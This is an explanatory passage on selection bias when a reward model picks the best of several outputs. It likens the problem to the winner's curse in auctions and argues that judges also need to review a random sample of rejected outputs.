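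Their theory assumes that the judge always knows which output is best. When a reward model picks the output and people see only the winners, its errors determine which scores they can correct. In the normal example, the best of 16 outputs scores 2.50 but has a true quality of 1.25. A developer who looked only at winners might conclude that the reward model's scores are 1.25 too high and subtract that from every score, although its errors on ordinary outputs average zero. Fitting a line that predicts quality from score, as described earlier, avoids this mistake.

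Such a line doesn't help with good outputs that never win. Suppose, in the same example, that 10 percent of answers use an unusual layout and the reward model scores them 2 points too low. Only about 5 of 1,000 judged winners would have that layout and reveal the error, compared with 100 in a random sample of 1,000 outputs. If the reward model instead scored the layout 2 points too high, such answers would win often and the judges would soon notice. Learning from winners therefore corrects overrating much faster than underrating.

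Bidders had some protection against this because they could also learn from auctions they lost. Production in explored areas was more or less public, so an oil company could see what it had missed on tracts it lost. Laboratory subjects learned partly from auctions they had not won, by working out how much money they would have lost if they had held the winner's signal. To get the same kind of information, a developer has to send judges a random share of the rejected outputs along with the winners.
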